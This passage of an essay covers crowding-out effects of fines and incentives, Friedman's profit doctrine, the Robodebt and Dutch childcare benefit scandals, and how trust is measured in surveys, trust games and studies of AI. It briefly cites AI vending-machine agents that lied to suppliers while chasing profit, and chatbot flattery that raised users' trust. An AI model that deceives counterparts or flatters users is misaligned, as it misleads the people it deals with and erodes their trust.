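Firms and public agencies often use fines, bonuses and targets to get people to cooperate without relying on trust. This approach assumes that people care mainly about what they gain or lose, and sometimes it leads them to do so. Economists call this effect crowding out, because the incentive drives out a reason for cooperating that people already had.

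### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without explanation. The other four never charged one. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

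| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The average dipped to 6.5 in the first week of the fine, then climbed to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks.

One explanation is that the fine removed parents' guilt. Suppose an extra half-hour is worth 12 shekels to a parent, and keeping a teacher waiting feels as bad as losing 15. The parent arrives on time. With a fine of 10, being late would feel as bad as losing 25 if the guilt remained. If the fine removes the guilt, the parent loses only 10 by being late, and so comes late. If the guilt doesn't return when the centre drops the fine, the parent loses nothing by being late. A fine of 20 would have worked with or without guilt, and Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a very large fine would probably have kept everyone punctual.

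"A Fine Is a Price" explains the increase in lateness without relying on guilt. The contract with parents set no penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared a serious response, such as the centre excluding their child, if they were late too often. The fine then gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. In the example, the 15 shekels would represent fear instead of guilt, and the arithmetic would be the same. The slow rise in lateness fits this account quite well, since parents would have needed a few weeks to test how the centres reacted. The study counted only late arrivals, so it is good evidence that a small fine can backfire but weaker evidence that the fine damaged anyone's sense of obligation.

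### Experiments on incentives

In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, Bowles (2008) reviewed 41 experiments on this question. He found that incentives commonly affect moral motives, and weaken them more often than they strengthen them. Economists had usually assumed that the two simply add up, in which case the parent's 15 shekels of guilt would have survived the fine.

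In one experiment, villagers in rural Colombia chose how much to take from a shared resource that stood for a forest. For eight rounds they took less than a selfish person would have, though more than was best for the group. The researchers then let some groups talk, and those groups took less. Other groups faced inspections and a fine too small to make restraint the more profitable choice. They held back at first, but by the last three rounds their choices were almost entirely selfish.

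Imposing incentives can also show a lack of trust. In an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld, one player acted as an employee and decided how much to produce for an employer, who could first set a minimum. Employees produced less when the employer set one, and most agreed afterwards that a minimum was a sign of distrust. When the minimum was low, employers who set one earned half as much as those who didn't.

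Fehr and Rockenbach found something similar in a trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee and names the amount they would like back. Some investors could also threaten to fine the trustee for returning less. Investors who declined this option earned 50% more than those who used it. Threatening a fine reduced the amount returned by 8% when the investor asked for an equal split, and by 38% when the investor asked for most of the gains.

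In other experiments, punishment strengthened cooperation. Low contributors to a common pot gave more after other members paid to punish them. The researchers had reshuffled the groups so that the punishers could not benefit. Bowles thinks the low contributors felt ashamed. Punishment is more likely to seem selfish when the punisher stands to profit from it. Students at Hokkaido University also contributed more when they knew that others would be punished for not cooperating, although their own incentives were the same. This is how the conditional cooperators described earlier should behave. After Ireland put a small tax on plastic bags in 2002, their use fell by 94%. Bowles suggests that the tax made carrying one socially unacceptable.

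So a penalty does not necessarily destroy cooperation, and much depends on whether people see it as fair and on whom it benefits. Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, which Bowles considers too short to show how people acquire lasting preferences.

An employer may profit from incentives even when they do harm. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter with Swiss students, the employer and employee together earned much more when they relied on trust than when the employer used financial penalties. But with the best-designed penalties, the employer's profit more than doubled, while the employee earned less than half as much. An employer that counted only its own profit would choose the penalties.

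### Friedman's profit doctrine

Kuipers's main example of such an objective comes from the economist Milton Friedman, whom *Trust and Cooperation* describes as arguing that firms should "focus purely on profits". The paper compares this with a payoff table that counts years in prison but leaves out trustworthiness. Kuipers thinks the habit of treating trust as negligible then spread from business to the wider culture.

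*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) put conditions on the pursuit of profit. A firm should increase its profits while it "stays within the rules of the game", which means competing "without deception or fraud". Friedman also expected executives to obey the law and "ethical custom". No amount of profit outweighs these limits, which makes them more like Sen's idea of commitment than Kuipers's trust term. The vending-machine agents that lied to suppliers would have broken Friedman's rules. Their instructions mentioned only the bank balance, and so included his profit goal without his conditions.

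Friedman thought a firm's spending on its local community was "entirely justified" if it helped the firm, for example by attracting better employees. He objected to executives who presented such spending as social responsibility. Kuipers is therefore not quite right to say that Friedman called it hypocrisy for a firm to act on concern for its community even when this served the firm's long-term interest. A firm that followed Friedman could invest in its customers' trust whenever it expected to profit from doing so, as the selfish players in a repeated game do.

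The condition still leaves gaps. Friedman opposed firms spending more to reduce pollution than the law or their own interest required, and the same reasoning would apply to trust. If the bookshop disclosed in its small print that it sold customers' records, it might not have deceived anyone. It is harder to say whether it had broken ethical custom, because Friedman did not specify what custom requires. Kuipers adds that a powerful firm may find it more profitable to manipulate the rules than to improve its product. Friedman relied on competition to make exploitation difficult, but customers can leave a firm only if they notice what it is doing and have somewhere else to go.

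Kuipers does not provide the evidence needed to show that profit-seeking has made people in general less trusting. In one study in Bowles's review, which used anonymous experiments in 15 small-scale societies, people from the societies most involved in markets made more generous offers and were more likely to reject unfair ones. This finding is a correlation, and trading with strangers differs from following Friedman, but it is evidence against the idea that commerce always teaches selfishness.

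### How Robodebt created a false debt

Competition does not protect people who rely on government benefits, because they can't switch to another government. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. According to the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated it, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the scheme was part of a package of measures that the government expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. Most of the savings were to come from Robodebt.

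By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid them over a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme divided this annual income equally among the 26 fortnights and compared each share with the income the person had declared. If the share was larger, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

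Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year and then stopped to study. The following example uses the same pattern with invented amounts. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, leaves her job and receives a student benefit from January to June. She correctly declares no income while on the benefit. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $400 a fortnight.

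| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Correct reduction in benefit | Reduction after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December (13 fortnights) | $2,000 | $1,000 | No benefit claimed | No benefit claimed |
| January to June (13 fortnights) | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $300 |

Although she owes nothing, the scheme calculates that the department overpaid her by $300 in each of 13 fortnights, or $3,900 in total. A 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, brings the claimed debt to $4,290.

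The error arises because the employer's record covers the full year. If it had shown that the job ended in December, the scheme would have assigned the income to those six months and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Averaging could also understate a debt. Under the rules in the example, someone who earned $800 every second fortnight and nothing in between should lose $200 of benefit in each fortnight with earnings, but their average of $400 a fortnight would not reduce their benefit at all.

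Few of the people affected had steady incomes. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the Royal Commission, gives the figures in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income throughout the year. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

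The department could have corrected many of these errors if people had sent in their payslips, but some of the jobs had ended five years earlier, and its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

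### Risk scores and penalties in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority checked parents who received the benefits, treated many of them as fraudsters and demanded repayments that some could not afford. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month.

From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on earlier applications to find features that tended to go with errors. The model gave applications a risk score, and staff examined those with high scores. One feature was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

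The score determined who was checked, but other rules set the consequences. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs, and those who could not prove that they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's benefit. Suppose a parent received €9,000 and had to contribute €1,000, but had receipts for only €800. Under this rule the parent had to repay all €9,000, although a proportionate rule might have required only €200. If the authority decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused them an affordable repayment plan.

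If the risk score doubles this parent's chance of a check from 2% to 4%, the average cost to such a parent rises from €4 to €8 under the proportionate rule and from €180 to €360 under the all-or-nothing rule. The score doubles the cost under either rule, but the cost is 45 times larger under the all-or-nothing rule. A discriminatory score would still have been wrong under the proportionate rule, because foreign parents would have faced more of the checks. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare, so removing the model would not have protected everyone.

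### The software, the target and the law

Robodebt could do harm with little software. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes an interim stage in which staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 cases. Automation then allowed the department to plan about 783,000 cases for 2016–17, up from the roughly 20,000 high-risk cases it had previously investigated each year. The software also caused some errors itself, sometimes deleting income that people had declared or counting earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

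The savings target helps explain why nobody checked the results more carefully. Under the earlier system, officers contacted people and could require employers to provide details. The expected savings depended on removing most of that work. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. The department counted on money from old cases, although the earlier investigations had probably already recovered most of what people owed. The savings estimate was based on mismatches between two records, which, like the proxies described earlier, were easy to count but did not necessarily mean that anyone owed money.

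Australian law required the department to use actual fortnightly income, so following it would have prevented the false debts. The department wrote in its plans in early 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and parents who appealed could lose even when the judges understood their case.

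Robodebt involved misconduct by officials as well as a badly specified objective. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal in 2015, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It judged both to be serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Adding a term for accuracy or trust to the software would not have stopped officials from hiding legal advice.

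Both governments also had chances to stop much earlier. Australian newspapers were reporting false debts by December 2016, and tribunals later ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the individual cases but continued the scheme, which was easier because the rulings were not public. Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This was a very weak test, since the department often had only an annual total. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound. The department kept raising new debts based on averaging alone until November 2019, so the harm continued for almost three years after the problem became public. In the Netherlands, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but the all-or-nothing rule lasted another two years.

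The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and that agencies publish their algorithms and rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that legal advice accompany any proposal to Cabinet that might need a change in the law. This non-software measure might have prevented Robodebt.

### Trust after the scandals

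There is little evidence on how either scandal affected trust. The inquiries set out to establish what officials had done and why, not to measure trust. The Royal Commission found that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", and those people probably trusted the department less afterwards. But testimony from people who were badly treated does not show how far trust fell, how long the change lasted or whether it extended to anyone else.

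National surveys of trust in government can't settle this by themselves. Australia announced its refunds in May 2020 and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021, both during the COVID-19 pandemic, which could itself have raised or lowered trust. A better study would compare people who received false debts with similar people who did not, before and after the letters arrived. Robodebt briefly made this possible, because the online system started with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and expanded to everyone else in September. A survey of both groups that August could have detected the early effects, though probably not those of debt collection.

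A clear fall in trust in the two agencies would not be enough to support Kuipers's larger claim, since it is sensible to stop trusting an agency that invents debts. The damage would spread if people also stopped claiming benefits they were entitled to, or came to distrust doctors and schools that had treated them well. Bowles's review gives some reason to expect a change in behaviour, because people in the experiments often gave less to someone who had shown distrust in them. Demanding money that a person does not owe is a much stronger sign of distrust than setting a minimum level of production in a laboratory game, but we can't infer from the laboratory results whether benefit recipients reacted in the same way.

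## Measuring trust with surveys and experimental games

A researcher studying people who had received false debts could ask whether they still trusted the agency or whether they trusted people in general, and the answers might be quite different. The researcher could also run an experiment to see what risks they took with a stranger. Surveys and experiments often give different results about who is trusting, and a small change in a question's wording can move a survey result by 20 percentage points.

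### The standard questions

Since 1972, interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked people in the United States to choose between two answers. The trusting one is that "most people can be trusted", and the cautious one is that "you can't be too careful" with others. The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, offers a similar choice, but its cautious option is "you need to be very careful in dealing with people" (Our World in Data, 2024). More than 60% of people in the Nordic countries pick the trusting answer, compared with about 26% in France and Italy and as few as 5% in countries such as Colombia and Peru.

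Questions about institutional trust usually name the institution. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks "how much do you trust the national government?" on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) counts answers from 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust and 0 to 4 as low or no trust.

The US polling organisation Pew Research Center instead asks how often people trust "the government in Washington to do what is right". *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that only 17% of Americans answered "just about always" or "most of the time" in September 2025. The following spring, the Partnership for Public Service, a US non-profit, asked Americans the OECD's question, and 27% expressed trust (*How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*). That was slightly less than the non-profit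 had found a year earlier, so the gap between the two polls probably comes from the different questions rather than a recovery in trust.

In 2017 the OECD published guidelines to help national statistical offices collect comparable figures on trust. Algan (2018), in *Trust and social capital*, favours the guidelines' definition, under which people trust someone, or an institution, if they believe that the other party will live up to their "expectations of positive behaviour". Like the definition Kuipers uses, this includes a favourable expectation, but it omits the willingness to be vulnerable. For example, someone may expect a neighbour to behave well but still not want to give them a house key.

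### Problems with the answers

Surveys often measure trust by asking people to choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful", but a person can be both trusting and careful. A driver who trusts the cross-traffic to stop but still glances at it might choose either answer. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* reports that 34% of Americans chose "most people can be trusted" over the cautious answer in Pew's 2023–24 survey, while 55% chose it in February 2025, when the alternative was that most people can't be trusted. Many Americans therefore seem to be both trusting and careful. The OECD's guidelines avoid the problem by recommending a scale from 0 to 10 for how much people trust "most people", with no mention of care.

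The wording also affects the trend. On the standard question, the trusting share of Americans fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Pew has asked the question without the cautious option only since 2018, and the trusting share on that version has risen slightly, from 52% to 55%. Nobody asked that version in the 1970s, so we can't tell how much of the long decline was a loss of trust and how much was a rise in caution. A rise in caution would still matter to Kuipers, because precautions take time and money.

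Respondents may also interpret "most people" differently. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, compared answers to the standard question with people's trust in particular groups, such as neighbours and people of another religion. In 41 of 51 countries, respondents mainly took the phrase to mean outsiders. In the others, it referred more to people they already knew, and its meaning was especially narrow in countries with a Confucian tradition. A high level of reported trust there may reflect trust in friends and relatives more than trust in strangers.

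Translation adds another difficulty. Translators have to decide how strong a warning to use in place of the English idiom "You can't be too careful." French uses one word, *confiance*, for both trust and confidence. Reeskens and Hooghe (2008), in *Cross-Cultural Measurement Equivalence of Generalized Trust*, tested three trust questions from the European Social Survey. The questions seemed to measure the same attitude in each country, but people with the same underlying trust scored differently in some countries, which makes comparisons of national averages unreliable. Changes within one country are safer to interpret, since the translation usually stays the same.

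Survey measures of trust are comparable over time only if the method of interviewing stays the same. In 2020, 58% of Americans told Pew's telephone interviewers that most people can be trusted, while 53% said so in a survey conducted mainly online a few months earlier. An analyst who combined the two results into one series could mistake the five-point difference for a change in trust.

One person's answer is less stable than a national average. Pew asked 4,451 Americans the same question in March 2020 and February 2025. 14% switched to the trusting answer and 11% switched away from it, although the overall share hardly changed. Some of these people had no doubt changed their minds, but others may have just answered differently on a different day. Carlin, Love and Smith (2017) report in *Measures of interpersonal trust* that answers to the standard question correlated at only 0.42 to 0.46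 with the same people's answers seven months later. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second, and 0 that it was no help.) Because random changes can easily hide a small effect, a study of how an AI system affects trust needs many participants.

### Trends that differ between countries

Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) gives comparable figures for 2020 and 2025 in twelve countries. The table shows the share of people in seven of those countries who said that most people can be trusted, rather than that most people can't.

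| Country | 2020 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 59% | 72% | +13 |
| Sweden | 71% | 83% | +12 |
| South Korea | 57% | 62% | +5 |
| United States | 53% | 55% | +2 |
| Italy | 43% | 43% | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 64% | −3 |
| France | 50% | 44% | −6 |

The trusting share rose in eight of the twelve countries, fell in two and stayed the same in two, though changes of two or three points could be due to chance. Chatbots became common during these years. If they had greatly reduced social trust wherever people used them, the large rises in Germany and Sweden would be hard to explain, but a smaller effect is still possible. The first surveys also took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made 2020 an unusual year. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025) reports differences between countries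 that are much larger than these changes, with the trusting share in 2025 ranging from 14% in Turkey to 83% in Sweden.

Trust in governments shows no common direction either. In the OECD's 2025 survey of 33 member countries, an average of 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% had low or no trust. In the 29 countries also surveyed in 2023, the share with high or moderately high trust barely changed, from 40.0% to 40.7%. But in Japan that share was 22 points higher in 2025 than in 2021, while in Greece it fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, according to ot.gr (2026), a Greek news site. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) finds that people tend to trust the police, the courts and the civil service considerably more than the national government.

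Some of the steepest declines happened long before chatbots were widely used. On a different survey question, the share of Greeks who tended to trust their government fell from over 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012, at the worst point of the country's economic crisis. In *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025) discuss possible reasons for the American decline in social trust, including political polarisation, inequality, the internet and time spent alone, but can't say that any of them caused it. They also find that each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before, so the national figure can fall as older people die, even if no individual becomes less trusting.

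Current AI can't have caused these early declines. Kuipers also blames firms and governments for pursuing narrow objectives, so the declines don't contradict him. But they don't particularly support him either, because the surveys measure how much people trust without recording why that changed.

### The trust game

Experiments avoid some of these problems by making people risk real money. The standard design comes from *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two strangers, a sender and a receiver, take part without meeting. Suppose the sender has 100 points, which the experimenter will later exchange for cash, and sends 60. The experimenter triples the 60 points, so the receiver gets 180 and decides how many to return. The sender finishes with 130 points if the receiver returns 90, but only 40 if the receiver returns nothing.

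In the original experiment, senders had $10 each and sent an average of $5.16, and receivers returned an average of $4.66. Two purely selfish players would have sent and returned nothing. Most senders took a risk, and on average senders got back slightly less than they sent.

Researchers usually treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness. But a sender's attitude to risk also affects the amount. Suppose a sender must choose between keeping all 100 points and sending 60, and expects to get back either 90 or nothing. Let p be the probability of getting 90. The expected result of sending is

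40 + 90p

Suppose a sender can keep 100 points, or send 60 of them with a probability p of getting 90 back and otherwise nothing. Sending leaves the sender with 40 + 90p points on average, which is more than 100 when p is above two thirds. Two senders might both think p is 70%, making the average 103. One sends, and the other, who hates to gamble, keeps the 100. Only the first would be classed as trusting, even though they have the same opinion of the receiver.

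Generosity can instead make senders look more trusting than they are. A sender who values each point the receiver gets at half a point of their own will send 60, because the receiver's 180 is worth 90 to them. They would do so even if they were sure of getting nothing back.

In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Cox (2004) measured the effect of generosity by changing the rules of the game. Senders in the ordinary game sent an average of $5.97 out of $10. When receivers could not return anything, making any money sent a gift, senders still gave an average of $3.63. By this estimate, about two fifths of the money sent in the ordinary game depended on the hope of a return. Receivers returned an average of $4.94 in the ordinary game, but $2.06 when they had the same amount of money but no sender had risked anything to provide it. Much of what they returned therefore seems to be a response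 to the sender's choice.

Fear of betrayal is harder to classify. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004, *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*) found that people wanted better odds to take a risk that depended on another person than to take the same risk on a random draw. Losing money to a person seems to hurt more than losing it to bad luck. This difference matches the distinction between the climber's partner and the rope, and a test that treats trust as just another gamble would miss it.

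### Whether surveys and games agree

Carlin and colleagues compared the standard question with the trust game among 2,375 people in seven countries. People who said that most people can be trusted sent more, but the correlation was only 0.11, so a person's survey answer accounted for about 1% of the variation in what they sent. The relationship was somewhat stronger between group averages. Across 167 studies, the correlation between the average amount sent and the country's score on the standard question was 0.22. Across the averages for 36 countries, it was 0.29, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

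The result is weak partly because both measures are noisy. When the same people repeated both, the game was about as inconsistent as the survey question. After correcting for errors in the survey answers, Carlin and colleagues estimated the individual-level correlation at 0.17. Another reason is that people in one country all face much the same strangers, so differences in how much they send depend largely on personality. The survey question may work better for comparing societies than for comparing people within one.

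The vagueness of "most people" seems to be an even bigger problem. In Spain, the correlation between the ordinary question and the ordinary game was 0.05. When Carlin and colleagues named the partner's group in both the question and the game, such as people from Madrid or supporters of a particular party, the average correlation rose to 0.40. Anyone studying whether an AI system has damaged trust would do well to ask about the people it might have affected, such as online sellers or job applicants, as well as people in general.

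Neither surveys nor games clearly match life outside the laboratory better. Both measures are associated with national income per person, but the survey question did better when Carlin and colleagues included games played by students, and the game did better when they left students out. Silver and colleagues found that 82% of Americans who trust most people said they would take in a neighbour's mail or water their plants, compared with 67% of the rest. But these are predictions about their own behaviour, and people who think well of others may also think well of themselves.

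*Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions* (Karlan, 2005) compared how members of a lending programme in Peru played the trust game with whether they later repaid their loans. People who returned more in the game were less likely to default. The amount people sent predicted their behaviour much less well, and Karlan suspected that some of those who sent large amounts simply liked to gamble. The game may therefore measure trustworthiness better than it measures trust.

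### Lost wallets

Researchers can also observe trustworthiness without telling people that they are in an experiment. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues sent assistants into banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 40 countries. Each assistant gave a member of staff a wallet, said they had found it in the street, and left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held about $13 in local currency. The researchers handed in more than 17,000 wallets and recorded how many staff emailed the owner.

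Staff reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94. Staff there reported 46% of the empty wallets, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one. Most people asked to predict the results expected reporting to fall as the sum rose. A model of people as simple income maximisers fails badly here, because an agent that cared only about money would have kept the fullest wallets.

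In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, some of the same researchers found that countries with higher scores on questions about social trust also tended to have higher rates of reporting lost wallets. This is good evidence that the standard question measures something real about a society. But it measures how honest people expect strangers to be, which can differ from the actual honesty that the wallets measure. When a Toronto newspaper dropped 20 wallets around the city in 2009, it got 16 back, although residents in an earlier survey had put the chance of a stranger returning one at about a quarter. Twenty wallets is a small sample, but the gap is large. If people already expect too little of strangers, a further fall in trust could do harm even if nobody became less honest.

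The wallet test can also underestimate honesty in some cultures when it relies on emails to the owner. *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in China, where Cohn and colleagues had found a very low reporting rate. Few staff emailed the owner this time either, but when the researchers went back for the wallets, they found that staff had kept many more of them safe than the emails suggested, and had waited for the owner to return.

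### Counting how often people check

Sending money in the trust game is both an act of trust and an act of cooperation. Perret and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to tell whether one leads to the other. They propose measuring trust by how rarely someone checks on a partner, as in the evolutionary models described earlier.

Suppose two restaurants buy fish from the same supplier every morning and pay on time. One chef opens every crate, and the other opens one in ten. They cooperate equally with the supplier, but the second chef trusts it more. If the supplier cheats and the second chef starts to open every crate, trust has fallen even though the orders continue. A researcher who counted only orders would miss this change and the extra work of checking.

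The same measure can also be applied to people who use AI. In *Trust or Check*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest observing whether a user verifies a chatbot's output or looks up how regulators have audited the chatbot. This requires no access to anyone's thoughts, so the method applies equally to people and software. It is mostly a proposal, since both papers develop mathematical models and neither tested the measure on people.

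People also skip checks for reasons other than trust. Suppose a check always catches an error that would otherwise waste an hour. If the check takes 2 minutes, it is worth making whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 30. If it takes 20 minutes, the chance must be above 1 in 3. A user who skips the quick check must think the chatbot very reliable, or be careless, while one who skips the slow check may think it quite unreliable. Comparisons are therefore fair only where checks take the same time and errors do the same harm. A company that made its chatbot's sources harder to find would reduce checking without increasing trust.

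### Trust in AI and trust between people

A study of AI may measure trust in the system, in a person who uses it, or in people generally. One can rise while another falls. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery increased users' trust in the chatbot but made them less willing to repair a relationship with another person. The table shows the methods that measure each kind of trust.

| Method | Whom or what the participant trusts |
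|---|---|
| Questionnaire about a chatbot | The AI system |
| Trust game with a chatbot | The AI system |
| Counting checks on a chatbot's answers | The AI system |
| Rating a profile or message that AI may have written | The person it represents |
| Game in which AI decides for another person | The AI system's decision, and perhaps the person it decides for |
| Question about "most people" | People in general |

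Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, list recent scales that cover anything from reliability to emotional attachment, so two studies that both report "trust in AI" may have measured different attitudes. Their own scale has ten items in three groups, covering how capable the system is, how well it relates to the user, and whether it provides explanations and sources that the user can check. They tested it on 934 people in China, who were mostly young and well educated. Lai and colleagues also warn against treating use as trust. An employee who doubts everything a chatbot writes may still use it every day because the employer requires it.

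*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) used a trust game to test whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems human. The 2,400 participants were recruited in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each talked with a version of GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food, and knew it was an AI system. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis and informal language, varied the speed of its replies and asked friendly questions. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

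Participants rated the humanlike version as more human and sent it more messages. But the average number of points they entrusted to the chatbot, out of 100, was almost the same for both versions. The results were precise enough to rule out a difference of 0.20 standard deviations or more. Self-reported trust varied between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike chatbots, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that looked human but was not especially sociable. These national results are only suggestive because each version had about 100 participants per country.

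This is good evidence that a friendly manner alone does not make people risk more on a chatbot after a short chat about food, but it may not apply to someone who has confided in the same system for months. The game also changes meaning when the partner is a machine, because a chatbot has no use for points. Senders have less reason to be generous, but they may see the decision as a bet on how somebody programmed the chatbot.

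### When AI writes or decides for someone

AI can also affect how much people trust each other. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to rate the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles. People who believed AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as people who believed the hosts had written them. But when people thought they were seeing a mixture of the two, they trusted a host less if the profile carried an AI label or if they suspected AI had written it. The researchers called this the replicant effect. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, cite a similar result for email, where people trusted writers less after learning that AI had helped them write.

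The replicant effect may grow or shrink as AI writing spreads. If everyone assumed that every host used AI, the first result suggests that trust might recover. While only some hosts use it, honest hosts whose writing resembles a chatbot's could lose bookings. Participants in this experiment rated hosts but did not book a room, so it is unclear how much their suspicions would affect decisions that put their money or safety at risk.

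In *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people discuss a policy question by text message and varied who could use suggested replies, the short ready-made answers that many messaging apps offer. When someone used the suggestions more, their partner tended to find them more cooperative and feel closer to them, probably because the suggestions were mostly cheerful. But people whose partners suspected them of using the suggestions got worse ratings.

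The researchers controlled who had access to the suggestions, but not who was suspected of using them. A participant might have suspected AI because the partner already seemed cold, so the poor impression would have caused the suspicion. The labels in the Airbnb study are stronger evidence of causation because the researchers decided which profiles carried them. Hohenstein and colleagues also asked about closeness and cooperation, which are related to trust but differ from accepting a risk.

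In *Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play several games for money, including a trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some cases ChatGPT made the decision for the other player, who still received the money. Participants who knew this were less trusting, less trustworthy and less cooperative than those who faced a person's own decision. The finding goes further than the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, in which people exploited AI agents and felt little guilt, because here a human being bore the loss.

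When participants knew only that ChatGPT might be deciding, they treated the other player no worse than usual. This result need not conflict with the replicant effect, because the two studies measured different things. The Airbnb participants could suspect one host and not another, and they penalised the hosts they suspected. In the games, participants had difficulty telling ChatGPT's decisions from a person's, so they had little basis for suspicion.

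Participants in the games often let ChatGPT decide for them, and did so more often when the other player would not find out. Someone who sends money to a stranger online may therefore be relying on software without knowing it. If the money does not come back, the sender will probably blame the stranger, and a survey would then record a fall in trust between people.

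## Finding out whether an AI system caused a change in trust

A survey that records a fall in trust can't show what caused it. Suppose people in a town trust one another less than they did three years ago, and many of them started using a chatbot in that time. The chatbot may be the cause, but so may a recession or a bitter election. Comparing residents who use the chatbot with those who don't accounts for these shared influences, because both groups lived through them. But the groups may have differed before anyone used the chatbot.

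The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports a survey of news readers in which 44% of chatbot users trusted AI-generated news, compared with 17% of non-users. The gap could exist because using chatbots builds trust in them, or because people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them.

### Distrust as a reason to use AI

Distrust of other people may also lead someone to a chatbot. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) call this "deferred trust" in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*. They asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia how much they trusted various people, then gave them 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. For each situation, the students chose to consult a chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose an adult 35% of the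 time and a chatbot 28%. Students who trusted people less tended to choose the chatbot more often.

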